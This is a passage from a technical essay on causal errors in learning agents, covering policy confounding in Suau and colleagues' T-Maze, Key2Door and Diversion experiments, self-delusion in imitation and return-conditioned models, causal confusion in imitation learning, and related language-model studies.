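Bareinboim and colleagues show that whether a learner can safely use the same records depends on what information it takes into account. In their example, physicians treat alcohol dependence in two stages and choose each treatment according to the patient's current condition. If there are no hidden common causes, a learner that takes these conditions into account can evaluate other treatment plans from the records. A learner that considers only plans that ignore the patient's condition cannot rely on the same reasoning, because its inputs omit a cause of the recorded treatments.

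A learner that conditions on everything that influenced its actions can stop doing so during training if its neural network learns to ignore some of that information. Observation-equivalence compares the observations available to the old and new policies, and an agent in the T-Maze always has access to its memory of the signal. But if its network has stopped using the signal, the network's estimates leave out something that influenced the agent's earlier actions. Schulte and Poupart's theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to those estimates.

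### When the missing variable influenced the action

An invented example shows how an agent's own records can mislead it. Suppose the routes to the two goals in the T-Maze share the same cells up to a junction. The two signals are equally likely, and we ignore the penalty for each step. Under its earlier policies, the agent remembered the signal and always chose the matching goal. It now trains on the records from those policies, using a network whose only input is the location.

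Whenever an earlier policy chose the green goal, it earned +1. Whenever it chose the purple goal, it also earned +1. The network therefore learns that both choices are worth +1. But if we make the agent choose green regardless of the signal, its average reward is

½ · (+1) + ½ · (−1) = 0.

The agent now lacks information that its earlier policies had, just as the colorblind person at the door lacks information that the person who could see the light had.

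The table also shows what happens if the earlier policies chose the matching goal only 90% of the time.

| What the learner uses | Goal chosen | Average reward in records, always correct | Average reward in records, 90% correct | Average reward under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | Green | +1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Location and green signal | Green | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Location and green signal | Purple | No records | −1 | −1 |

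If the earlier policies were always correct, a network trained on their records to predict rewards can stop using the signal, because predicting +1 every time is never wrong. With the 90% policies, a prediction based on location alone is sometimes wrong, so the signal is useful. But a network that still ignores it will overestimate both goals by 0.8.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a standard correction, *inverse propensity weighting*. To estimate the effect of always choosing green, the learner divides the reward from each green choice by the probability that the earlier policy would make that choice after the signal it saw. That probability is 0.9 after a green signal and 0.1 after a purple one, so the estimate is

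½ · 0.9 · (+1 / 0.9) + ½ · 0.1 · (−1 / 0.1) = 0,

which is correct. The learner doesn't need to read the signal itself if the agent stored these probabilities when it acted. But the method can't rescue the records of a policy that was always correct, because they contain no green choices after a purple signal to give extra weight to.

An agent that makes this mistake will probably discover it, because once it starts choosing by location alone, it will pick the wrong goal half the time and its new records will have an average reward of 0. Gasse and colleagues similarly argue that learners misled by watching others can learn the true effects of their actions with enough experience of their own. If the old records stay in the replay buffer, they may slow the agent's correction.

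### When the average depends on the policy

A missing variable can cause problems even if it doesn't influence the current action. Take the simplified two-row maze again, where q is the chance that the agent enters the row matching its signal. Suppose the agent then forgets the signal and chooses its goal by row alone, apart from occasional random choices.

Given the row, the agent's choice of goal is independent of the signal. Action sufficiency therefore holds even for a learner that sees only the row. Choosing green from the upper row earns 2q − 1 on average in the records, and it earns the same if we make the agent choose green there, so the agent's estimate of its action's effect is correct.

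But this effect is an average over two signals, and the policy determines how often each one occurs in the upper row. In the formula behind the lemma, the signal is now the unobserved variable z:

P^π(y | upper, do(a)) = Σ P^π(z | upper) · P(y | upper, z, a).

The first factor depends on how the policy chose its opening move, while the second depends only on the environment. At q = 0.9, choosing green from the upper row is worth 0.8. If the agent switches to choosing its opening move without using the signal, the same choice from the same row is worth 0. Gasse and colleagues guarantee that it doesn't matter which policy collected the data, but only for predictions from the full history, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that uses only the row.

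A medical trial can have the same problem. If a drug works only in young people and a hospital tests it on a group that is 90% young, randomization gives a correct average effect for that group, but the result will be wrong for a group with a different mix of ages. Likewise, the agent has correctly measured the effect of its action among the situations its policy usually produces, but the ice in the T-Maze puts it in a different mix of situations.

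Reweighting the last action would not help here, because the signal had no influence on it. The learner would also have to reweight the opening move, and Bareinboim and colleagues' formula does correct for every step. With q = 0.9, the formula would give the correct value of 0 for a policy that always goes up and then chooses green. With q = 1, the records contain no agent that went up after a purple signal, so the correction is impossible.

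This error is harder for the agent to discover than the one at the junction, where relying on location immediately lowers its reward. In the two-row maze with q = 1, relying on location does not lower the agent's reward on its usual routes.

### When the agent never took the action

The equality is also no use for an action that the agent never takes in a given situation. If π(a | o) is zero, the agent has no records from which to estimate P(outcome | o, a). This is why Gasse and colleagues require every action to have some chance of occurring, a condition that Bareinboim and colleagues call *positivity*.

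The soccer player has this problem even though she knows her own health. She never shoots when she is injured, so she can't learn from experience what would happen if she did. In Schulte and Poupart's model, the shot would never go in. A neural network would still estimate her chance of scoring, and might give an injured player the same chance as a healthy one.

Occasional random actions can fill such gaps, given enough time, but they are less effective against the other two errors. In both the junction and the two-row maze, an agent that followed the signal only 90% of the time still overestimated the green goal by 0.8 when it used location alone. Keeping the signal would remove those two errors but would not supply missing records.

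### Is a deliberate act an intervention?

Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether people should treat their own choices as interventions. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his textbook *Causality*, Pearl (2013) distinguishes an *act* from an *action*. An act is behavior seen from outside, and it provides evidence about its causes, such as the person's beliefs and circumstances. An action is an option that someone is still considering, and she can ask what it would cause without treating it as evidence of why she might choose it.

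Schulte and Poupart use these terms for reinforcement learning, calling recorded decisions acts and the learner's own choices actions. If the coach sees a player near the goal who doesn't shoot, the coach can infer from that act that the player is injured and that a shot would have had no chance of going in. If the coach has seen only where the player is standing and is considering telling the player to shoot, the coach can't infer anything about the player's health from that order, and the shot has a 1/4 chance of going in.

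When an agent learns from its own behavior, each choice is an action while the agent is deciding and an act once it is in the replay buffer. As an act, it may carry information about a signal that the network no longer reads.

Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) uses causal graphs to examine a dispute between two schools of decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an option by what they would expect to be true if they learned they had chosen it, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it would cause. The two schools can disagree when an option is a sign of something it doesn't cause, as a visit to the doctor is a sign of illness.

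Glymour and Meek argue that much of this debate is misplaced. The disputes are about whether we condition on an event E or on a separate event I, an action to bring E about. In the doctor example, the visit (E) is evidence of illness, but the lottery result that sends someone there (I) is not. Both give ordinary conditional probabilities, so the two schools could use the same formula and still disagree about whether a deliberate choice is more like E or I. Hitchcock (2016) takes up their proposal that causal decision theory is about interventions and extends it to choices involving crystal balls and time travelers.

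A choice can be free without being an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action can't play the central role older theories of causation gave it, and replaces it with the more precise notion of an intervention. Fisher's farmers, for example, freely chose where to use their pesticides, but the quality of the land still influenced their choices.

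For a program, it is more useful to ask which information could have affected the choice. Adaptive Agents' *Measure-Theoretic Causality* describes a robot whose actions cannot depend on what its friend privately knows, and notes that this restriction produces essentially the same independences as an intervention. By this standard, a choice can count as an intervention with respect to some facts and not others. When an agent at the junction has just seen a green signal and picks the green goal, its choice is an intervention with respect to everything it could not observe, but not with respect to the signal.

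Causes that an agent cannot observe might also influence its choices, as when a gambler doesn't realize that drink is making him reckless. Schulte and Poupart reply that a program's interface defines its possible inputs, so the causes of its choices are unlikely to be hidden from it. When the program uses its records, it still has to treat its past choices as possible evidence about what it had observed, without treating its current choice as evidence about facts it has never observed.

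## Can an agent mistake its own actions for evidence about the world?

If you watch a well-informed person make a choice, you learn something about what she knows. A program that imitates her can wrongly treat its own choices as the same kind of evidence, even though it made them without knowing what she knows. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). It can arise when designers fit a model to recordings of an expert and then let the model act in the expert's place.

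### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize, worth +1, and the other contains a frog, worth −1. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. The designers fit a model to recordings that show which box she opened (a) and what she found (o), but not θ.

The model predicts the expert accurately. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once she opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right.

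Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know θ, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it calculates

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1.

It would have been just as certain of winning with box 2, yet it will win only half the time.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The location of the prize had no influence on the choice, so the choice can't reveal the location:

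P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

Here are the two ways of updating on an action and its result, where ∝ means that you divide by the total over all values of θ:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. This term is evidence about θ when the expert chose a. But when the model chose a without knowing θ, its chance of choosing a was the same for every θ, so the term should drop out.

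You can't tell from the recordings alone which formula is right, because the expert's recordings would look the same if opening a box made the prize appear there. In that case, as Ortega and colleagues point out, choosing box 1 really would determine where the prize was.

### Losing and becoming more confident

The error gets worse over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with five slot machine arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates her without knowing which arm is best.

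Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If the model treats the pull as the expert's choice, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. It then multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75 = ⅓ for the missing payout. Together, the two updates double the odds that arm 3 is best, even though the arm just lost. The table tracks the model through several such losses.

| Losing pulls of arm 3 | Probability that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as evidence | Probability that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as interventions |
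|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of them it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and collected five payouts. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and mostly pulled the best one by the end of every run. Three runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the pattern is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

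### When the error disappears

Self-delusion can occur only when θ is hidden from the model. If the model observes θ, its choice adds no information about θ, so both formulas give the same prediction.

The two formulas also agree if the observations reveal θ. Suppose the expert with the boxes errs 1% of the time. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, both formulas put the prize in box 2. (With an expert who never errs, the first formula gives 0/0, because the model has never seen anyone find a frog.) The slot machines are harder because no single payout identifies the best arm. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small in the many domains where observations are rich enough to identify the task.

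Ordinary reinforcement learning agents also avoid the error, at least in this form. Their designers treat an action as an input that the agent supplies, not as a random event to predict, which leads to the second formula. The models at risk are those that predict actions and observations as a single stream, as language models do.

### Asking for a good result

Some systems choose actions by conditioning on success. The Decision Transformer, for example, is a sequence model trained on recorded episodes labeled with their returns. To use it, you specify a high return, and the model predicts the next action.

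Ortega and colleagues argue that conditioning a model on a desired return can produce the same delusion, because the return depends on θ as well as on the action. Suppose there is a third box that always gives a reward of 0.5, and the expert occasionally opens it. When conditioned on a return of 1, the model never picks the third box, because no recorded episode with that return includes it. It opens box 1 or 2 at random and gets an average return of 0. The expert could achieve a return of 1 by using knowledge that the model lacks.

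Luck can cause a similar failure without any informed expert. In a gambling game from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, the recorded player chooses each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but −2.5 on average. Among the episodes that paid 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the gamble, so a model asked for 1 earns

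⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, however much data it has. In their experiments, a Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at best in this game, where 1.0 was possible. Their own method reached 1.0. It groups episodes so that an episode's group carries no information about luck, and then asks for a group's average return.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly imitating only the successful episodes cannot lower the success rate. The gambling game doesn't contradict this. If success means a return of exactly 1, the success rate rises from ½ to ⅚, but a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a high average return. Russo's proof assumes that the recorded policy chose its actions based on the same state that the learner sees. The prize-or-frog problem breaks this assumption, and the success rate drops from 100% for the expert to 50% for her imitator.

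A model's action can even be misleading evidence about what the model itself will do next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond, because they usually pick a heart later. A model trained on their games and conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then pick two more diamonds and win. Retraining it on its own winning games raises that share to ½, then ⅔, then ⅘. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy if the original players sometimes try every action.

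### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

To get a model that treats its past actions as interventions, Ortega and colleagues propose changing how it trains:

1. The trainers pick a hidden fact θ and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action that the expert might take, and draws its own action from these probabilities.
3. The expert reveals what she would have done. The model's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to her action. This signal is *counterfactual*, because nobody carries out her action.
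4. The environment responds to the model's action. The model receives a similar penalty based on the probability it gave to that response, which is the *factual* signal.
5. The model's action and the response go into its history, and the expert's action does not.

The model now chooses every action in the history without knowing θ, so it can learn about θ only from the responses to those actions. After one losing pull of arm 3, a model trained on the expert's answers would choose that arm again with a probability of about 14%. A model trained on the expert's own recordings would choose it again with a probability of 27%, because an expert who chose arm 3 and lost probably had a good reason to choose it.

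The drawback is that the expert has to be available during training. Recordings are not enough, because once the model departs from one, nobody knows what would have happened next. The trainers can't splice in another recording that begins with the model's action, since θ may have been different in that episode. Ortega and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

A model may be able to correct its predictions without an expert if it can practice. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the last five varied. The recorded experts knew the whole combination, so whenever they flipped one of the last five, it ended up in the correct setting. The model learned to expect that its own flips would also end up correct.

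The researchers then had the model play, marked its failures as failures, and trained it on those games. A measure of the error in its predictions of success fell from 1.386 to 0.177, but its rate of solving the padlock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. This makes sense because a model can learn from practice that it is guessing without learning the combination.

### How this differs from policy confounding

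In the T-Maze, the agent has seen the signal itself. Comparing the two errors one step at a time shows where they part:

| Step | Self-delusion with the boxes | Policy confounding in the T-Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on a fact | The expert knows where the prize is | The agent sees the signal |
| The action becomes a sign of the fact | Her choice of box reveals the location | The agent's route reveals the signal |
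| The learner relies on the sign | It never had access to the fact | It has stopped keeping track of the fact |
| Something else produces the sign | The model picks a box at random | The ice moves the agent to the other route |
| The inference fails | The model is sure of a prize | The agent heads for the wrong goal |

The two errors need different corrections. The model with the boxes should not treat its own choice as evidence. A T-Maze agent that did the same would lose useful information, because its first move depended on the signal. It should instead keep track of the signal, or at least of that move.

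Self-delusion also shows up sooner than the T-Maze agent's mistake, because a model that guesses between the boxes finds a frog half the time.

The two can also occur together. In the earlier junction example, the network given only the location predicts a reward of +1 for either goal, just as the model predicts a prize in either box. The agent's earlier policy, which followed the signal, corresponds to the expert.

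### The brake light

A program that learns from a demonstrator's data can also go wrong when nothing is hidden from it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this *causal confusion* in their paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a program learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is ahead. A second program that can't see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

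An invented example shows why the recordings don't expose the mistake. Suppose 1,000 recorded moments include ten stops of ten moments each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" misses the first moment of each stop and brakes for one moment too long at the end, which makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate. But when the program drives, the light is off at first and only braking turns it on, so the program never brakes.

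The learner treats a trace of its own previous action as if an informed driver had produced it, much as in self-delusion. The problem also resembles policy confounding, because the learner has access to the information it needs but doesn't use it, so action sufficiency can't prevent this error. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen.

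To fix this, they first train a single policy network on random subsets of the input variables, so that it can act on any subset. They then use targeted interventions to find the right subset. One way is to let the network act with different subsets and compare the rewards. A version that relies on the light would soon crash and earn less reward than one that relies on the road. The other way is to ask the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree.

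### Tests on language models

Language models may be prone to self-delusion because their own output becomes part of the text they are continuing. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps telling a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu, even after the customer has corrected it twice. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a model unsure who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell" and then treat the name as established. This could happen because the people who wrote its training text usually had some reason for the names they gave.

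*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's past mistakes lead to new ones. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as words came up one at a time. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the less accurate the models became at turn 100, even though an answer counted as correct if it properly updated the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but they still became less accurate when errors were added.

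This resembles self-delusion if the hidden fact is how careful the writer is. A page of wrong sums is good evidence of a careless writer, who will probably make more mistakes. But the models may just have been continuing a pattern. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the false evidence rather than corrected for it.

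The slot machine example predicts that a model may become more likely to repeat an action after it fails. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports this effect in six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a model's record showed a failed call to a software tool and its error message, the average probability of the same call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

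Gumaan attributes most of this to copying. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement left 83% of the effect, so the presence of the call in the text seems to matter most. Self-delusion would also produce this result, since the choice itself is the false evidence. Stronger evidence for copying is that replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. This doesn't rule out self-delusion either, because the description may also give less information about what the model chose.

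Models also give a lot of weight to claims that appear in their own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid puzzle with a sentence claiming that, on a second look, its second-choice move was correct, though no second look had taken place. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 95% or more. Because the researchers wrote the sentence, the experiment doesn't show how often a model misleads itself this way unprompted.

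To treat its own words as interventions, a model would first have to distinguish them from words written by others. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found signs of this ability in models further trained as assistants. These models' uncertainty about the next word was three to four times lower when they were continuing their own text than when they were reading text from elsewhere. Models without this further training showed no sign of recognizing their own text, and neither did assistants with about 2 billion parameters. But a model that recognizes a sentence as its own doesn't necessarily discount it as evidence, and lower uncertainty could make the model more committed to a guess.

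Training a model on its own answers can cause trouble if it had extra information when it wrote them. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer math problems with and without the solution in view. They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind.

| Model | Score on AIME 2024, a math competition | Score on MATH500, a set of math problems |
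|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Trained on answers written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Trained on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

With the solution in view, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer, compared with 183 times without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the trained copy had learned a confident style that made sense only for a writer who knew the solution. This resembles the prize-or-frog problem, with one model as both expert and imitator. But the answers written with the solution in view were also about one-sixth as long, so the copy may have performed worse partly because it had learned to do less work.

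More training of this kind cannot remove the mismatch. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under a standard training objective, a student without the teacher's extra information can at best match the teacher's behavior averaged over what that information might have been. In the two-box example, the student would choose each box half the time.

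## What happens when trained agents are forced off their usual path?

Suau and colleagues ran experiments to find out whether training produces agents that ignore the signal, a question the theory of policy confounding leaves open. They trained agents in three small mazes and repeatedly tested them in altered versions that forced them off their usual route.

### The design

The experiments used two algorithms, PPO and DQN, each with a small network of two layers of 128 artificial neurons. The networks had no built-in memory, so in the two mazes that require memory, the input was a stack of the agent's most recent observations. An agent "remembers" the signal if its network still responds to the old observation that contains it. Each result is an average over 10 training runs with different random seeds, so the runs differ only in chance events such as the network's starting weights.

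The agents trained only in the original mazes, but the researchers periodically tested them in both the original and altered versions. Each time, they used the same network weights in both versions, so any difference in return must come from the alteration or from chance. Repeating the tests throughout training also shows when a weakness appears.

PPO trained on fresh batches of 128 steps, while DQN stored its experience in a replay buffer with room for 100,000 steps. DQN began with purely random actions and reduced them to zero over the first 20,000 steps. In Suau's thesis, the curves for the two memory mazes end at 100,000 steps, so the buffer would still contain the agent's first random actions at the end of the run, long after the agent had stopped exploring.

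### Three forced detours

The ice in the T-Maze only forces moves that the agent could always make for itself.

*Key2Door* is a corridor with a key at the beginning and a door at the far end. During training, the agent starts each episode near the key. It observes only its location, so it has to work out from the earlier locations in its stack whether it has the key. Once it always fetches the key before heading for the door, it can treat being far along the corridor as proof that it has the key. In the altered version, the agent starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. It should walk back to fetch it, but an agent that relies on its current location will go straight to the door.

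An agent could also reach that cell without the key during training, by heading for the door too soon. But in training the agent always walked to the cell, so its stack contained earlier locations, whereas in the test it has no history.

*Diversion* is a grid with two rows and seven columns. The agent's best route runs along the top row to a goal with a reward of +1, and a red cell gives a reward of −1. The agent observes eight binary digits, seven for the column and one for the row. An agent on the best route never enters the bottom row, so the row digit never changes and the network can ignore it. In the altered version, a diversion sign in the middle of the maze forces the agent into the bottom row. The agent could also have moved there during training.

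Suau describes the forced paths as both possible and probable in the original mazes, but they are probable only while the agent is exploring. By the time it settles on a policy, it may not have taken them for tens of thousands of steps.

### PPO gets worse and DQN does not

In all three mazes, PPO's return at first rose in both the original and the altered version, but began to fall in the altered version as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in both versions of each maze, and still did long after its policy had converged.

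Suau and colleagues published these results as curves, without listing final scores. DQN's returns still differed slightly between the original and altered mazes. In the 2023 version of the paper, they attribute this gap to the penalty of 0.1 per step, since the shortest path is longer in every altered maze. The gap is not a sign of confusion, because two extra steps in the T-Maze would reduce an agent's return by 0.2, whereas going to the wrong goal instead of the right one would reduce it by 2.

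PPO's return in the altered mazes rose at first and then fell as the agents continued training in the original maze, so the altered mazes were not simply too difficult for it. A developer who tracked only the return in the original maze would have seen no sign of this decline.

But the early rise doesn't prove that the PPO agents once used the right information. An agent that stops wandering and walks quickly to either goal incurs fewer step penalties, so its return can improve even if it chooses a goal at random. The researchers had to examine the networks to find out what the agents relied on.

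### Is it just a memory problem?

Limited memory might explain the agents' failures in the T-Maze and Key2Door. In the T-Maze, the stack held the last 10 observations. An agent on the best route reaches its goal after eight steps, which is just short enough to keep the signal in the stack. The ice makes the trip longer, so the signal could drop out of the stack before the agent has to choose a goal.

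This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the DQN agents coped with the longer trip. When Suau repeated the T-Maze experiment in 2025 with a stack of 30 observations, one of his versions of PPO still did poorly on the ice.

Diversion is a cleaner test because the agent doesn't need memory. Its current observation always includes its row, even after the sign has forced it into the bottom row. PPO's performance declined in Diversion too, so the problem doesn't require hidden information, and a network can stop using a digit that it receives at every step.

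### Swapping the signal

To see whether PPO's network used the signal, Suau and colleagues tampered with its input. They took the stack of observations that an agent had at a given cell of the T-Maze, changed the recorded signal from green to purple, and left everything else alone. They then gave both stacks to the network and compared the probabilities it assigned to each action. (They also tried the opposite swap, from purple to green.)

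Their measure of the difference was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If p(a) is the probability of action a with the original stack and q(a) is its probability with the altered one, then

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)), where the sum runs over all actions.

The result is zero if the swap makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Suppose an agent near the goals has two actions and moves up with probability 0.9 after a green signal. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 1.76 if the swap reduces this probability to 0.1, but only about 0.002 if the swap reduces it to 0.88.

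The researchers did this at four points in training:

| Training steps | Influence of the signal near the goals | Influence of the signal at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none (divergences on the order of one millionth) | Almost none |
| 10,000 | Strong in the top right cell | Growing over the rest of training |
| 30,000 | Weaker | Growing |
| 100,000 | None | Strong |

So the network learned to use the signal where the agent chooses between the goals, but later stopped doing so. By the end, the signal affected only the agent's first move, and after that the agent relied on its location.

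Swapping the signal and adding ice are complementary tests. The swap gives the agent a false memory but leaves it on its usual route, while the ice moves the agent but leaves its memory intact. Together they can distinguish three kinds of agent:

| What the agent uses to choose a goal | If the signal is swapped | If the agent slides on the ice |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | It chooses the wrong goal | It chooses the right goal |
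| The location it reached on its first move | No change | It chooses the right goal |
| Its current location | No change | It chooses the wrong goal |

The swap alone can't distinguish the second kind of agent from the third. The stack also contains earlier locations, and the agent's location after its first move accurately records the signal, even on the ice. An agent that used this record would ignore the swap and still choose correctly. The PPO agents ignored the swap near the goals and also did badly on the ice, which fits the third kind.

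Suau later made a similar comparison in Diversion by measuring how much an agent's action probabilities differed between the top and bottom rows of each column. An agent trained with PPO on raw action values ignored the row after 10,000 steps. An agent can therefore stop using a variable it needs even when its network can observe everything.

### How the shortcut forms

These results suggest the following sequence:

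1. The agent explores. In the T-Maze, it reaches both sides of the maze after both signals.
2. It learns the true cause of the reward. Location alone often predicts the wrong reward, so training makes the network use the signal near the goals.
3. It settles on one route for each signal.
4. It stops seeing counterexamples, because its location now always matches the signal.
5. It forgets. Training continues to adjust the network's weights, but the new data no longer penalize it for ignoring the signal.

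Suau and colleagues link the last step to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from old data as they train on new data. They see no reason for an agent to adopt the shortcut while its policy is still changing, and they expect the problem mainly at the end of training. They add that a shortcut formed earlier could keep the agent from improving its policy further.

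Figures from Suau's 2025 paper show how quickly counterexamples can disappear. He ran a series of fixed policies in Key2Door and counted how often an agent in the last cell before the door didn't have the key. The agent has two actions to choose from, so taking the better action half the time is the same as acting at random.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Share of visits to the last cell without the key |
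|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 90% | Less than 0.1% |

An agent that still makes a mistake at one step in five is almost never in that cell without the key. Even if it spent all 128 steps of a PPO batch there, it would lack the key at fewer than one of those steps on average. The network may therefore start losing information about whether the agent has the key well before the policy looks settled.

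The first row also shows that the policy is only partly responsible for the correlation in Key2Door. Even a random agent has the key on 83% of its visits to the last cell, because every episode begins near the key. But in the T-Maze, a random agent's location gives no information about the signal.

Why the signal's influence should grow at the start of the T-Maze is less obvious, since an agent that remembers the signal can set off in either direction and still take a shortest route. One plausible explanation is that the shortcut reinforces itself. Once the network relies a little on location near the goals, the agent gets more reward if it starts out on the matching side. It then starts on that side more often, which makes location a better guide and the signal less useful later on. In Suau's 2025 experiment, the agents that lost the signal did take increasingly consistent routes as training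 went on. But this doesn't show which change came first, and four snapshots from one maze aren't enough to establish the whole sequence of changes.

### Testing another agent

The same approach can work for other agents. For the coffee robot from the beginning, it would go as follows:

1. Find a variable that the agent should need but that its usual route makes redundant. In the printer room, this is the order.
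2. Save copies of the agent during training. For each copy, swap this variable in otherwise normal inputs and measure how much the action probabilities change. If changing "copies" to "coffee" in the printer room once made a difference but no longer does, the robot has probably learned a shortcut.
3. Force a detour that was possible in training, and leave the variable correct. Here, block the corridor during a coffee order.
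4. Run the same detour with an agent known to use the variable, or with an earlier copy that passed step 2. This shows whether the detour is manageable and how much return it costs even a good agent.

The last step helps avoid wrongly blaming policy confounding. If the robot responds to the swapped order but still fails when the corridor is blocked, the failure may have another cause, such as poor navigation on the longer route.

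*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) used a similar intervention before anyone had named policy confounding. In one of its experiments, an agent receives a cue about where to find a reward and could remember the cue either in its internal memory or through its position in the room. Both methods lead to the reward in ordinary runs, so the experimenters moved the agent partway through a run to find out which one it used. If it returned to its original wall and collected the reward, it must have been using its internal memory.

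### Two algorithms and three toy mazes

The contrast between PPO and DQN fits the idea that old data protect an agent, but can't prove it because the algorithms differ in other ways. PPO adjusts the policy directly, while DQN learns action values. In the published settings, DQN also trains on 256 stored samples after every five steps, or about 51 samples per step of experience, while PPO uses each sample three times. Suau has since suggested that the way most versions of PPO rescale advantages within each batch could also cause its failure. Comparing DQN agents that differ only in buffer size is a better test of the role of old data.

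The averages also don't show how much individual agents varied. Whether a T-Maze agent's two routes overlap depends partly on chance, so a middling average on the ice could come from 10 somewhat unreliable agents, or from a mix of agents that always choose the wrong goal and agents that never do.

Suau and colleagues designed all three mazes to bring out the effect, and they leave open how often it occurs in realistic settings. They argue that the failure of standard methods on such simple tasks is worrying. That is a fair reason to look for the problem in other settings, but the mazes' simplicity may also make the shortcut easier to learn. In each maze, the agent repeats the same short routes thousands of times, and a single variable it already uses to navigate can replace the one it ignores.

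## Does the problem appear outside small mazes?

Before policy confounding had a name, researchers reported agents that scored well in training and then failed after a small disturbance. Suau and colleagues cite several of these reports as early evidence of the problem. Most of those researchers explained the failures differently, and an agent can also fail off its usual path without having learned any false correlation.

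### A test with random actions

One way to test whether a policy produces a correlation is to choose the agent's actions at random in the same environment. If the correlation weakens or vanishes, the policy was producing at least part of it. In the T-Maze it vanishes. In Key2Door it only weakens, because every episode begins near the key, and in Suau's 2025 counts even a random agent usually has the key by the time it reaches the last cell. In CoinRun it doesn't change, because the designers fixed the coin's position.

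Clocks often fall in between. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor, and at each step it moves one cell to the right with probability p and otherwise stays put. After n steps, it is np cells from the start on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). If p is 1, the agent is always in cell 100 after 100 steps, so a clock gives its exact position. If p is 0.5, its average position after 100 steps is cell 50, with a standard deviation of 5 cells. The clock is still a rough guide to the agent's position because the agent never goes backwards. If the agent instead steps left or right with equal probability, its average position never changes, and the clock only indicates how far it may have strayed.

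The test has two limits. A simulated humanoid that moves at random soon falls over and never reaches most of the states that matter, so you would have to mix random actions into a competent policy instead. The test also doesn't show whether an agent relies on a correlation. Finding that out requires changing one variable and leaving the rest alone, as Suau and colleagues did when they swapped the signal. Without such an experiment, you can't rule out that the agent fails in some situations simply because it had no practice in them.

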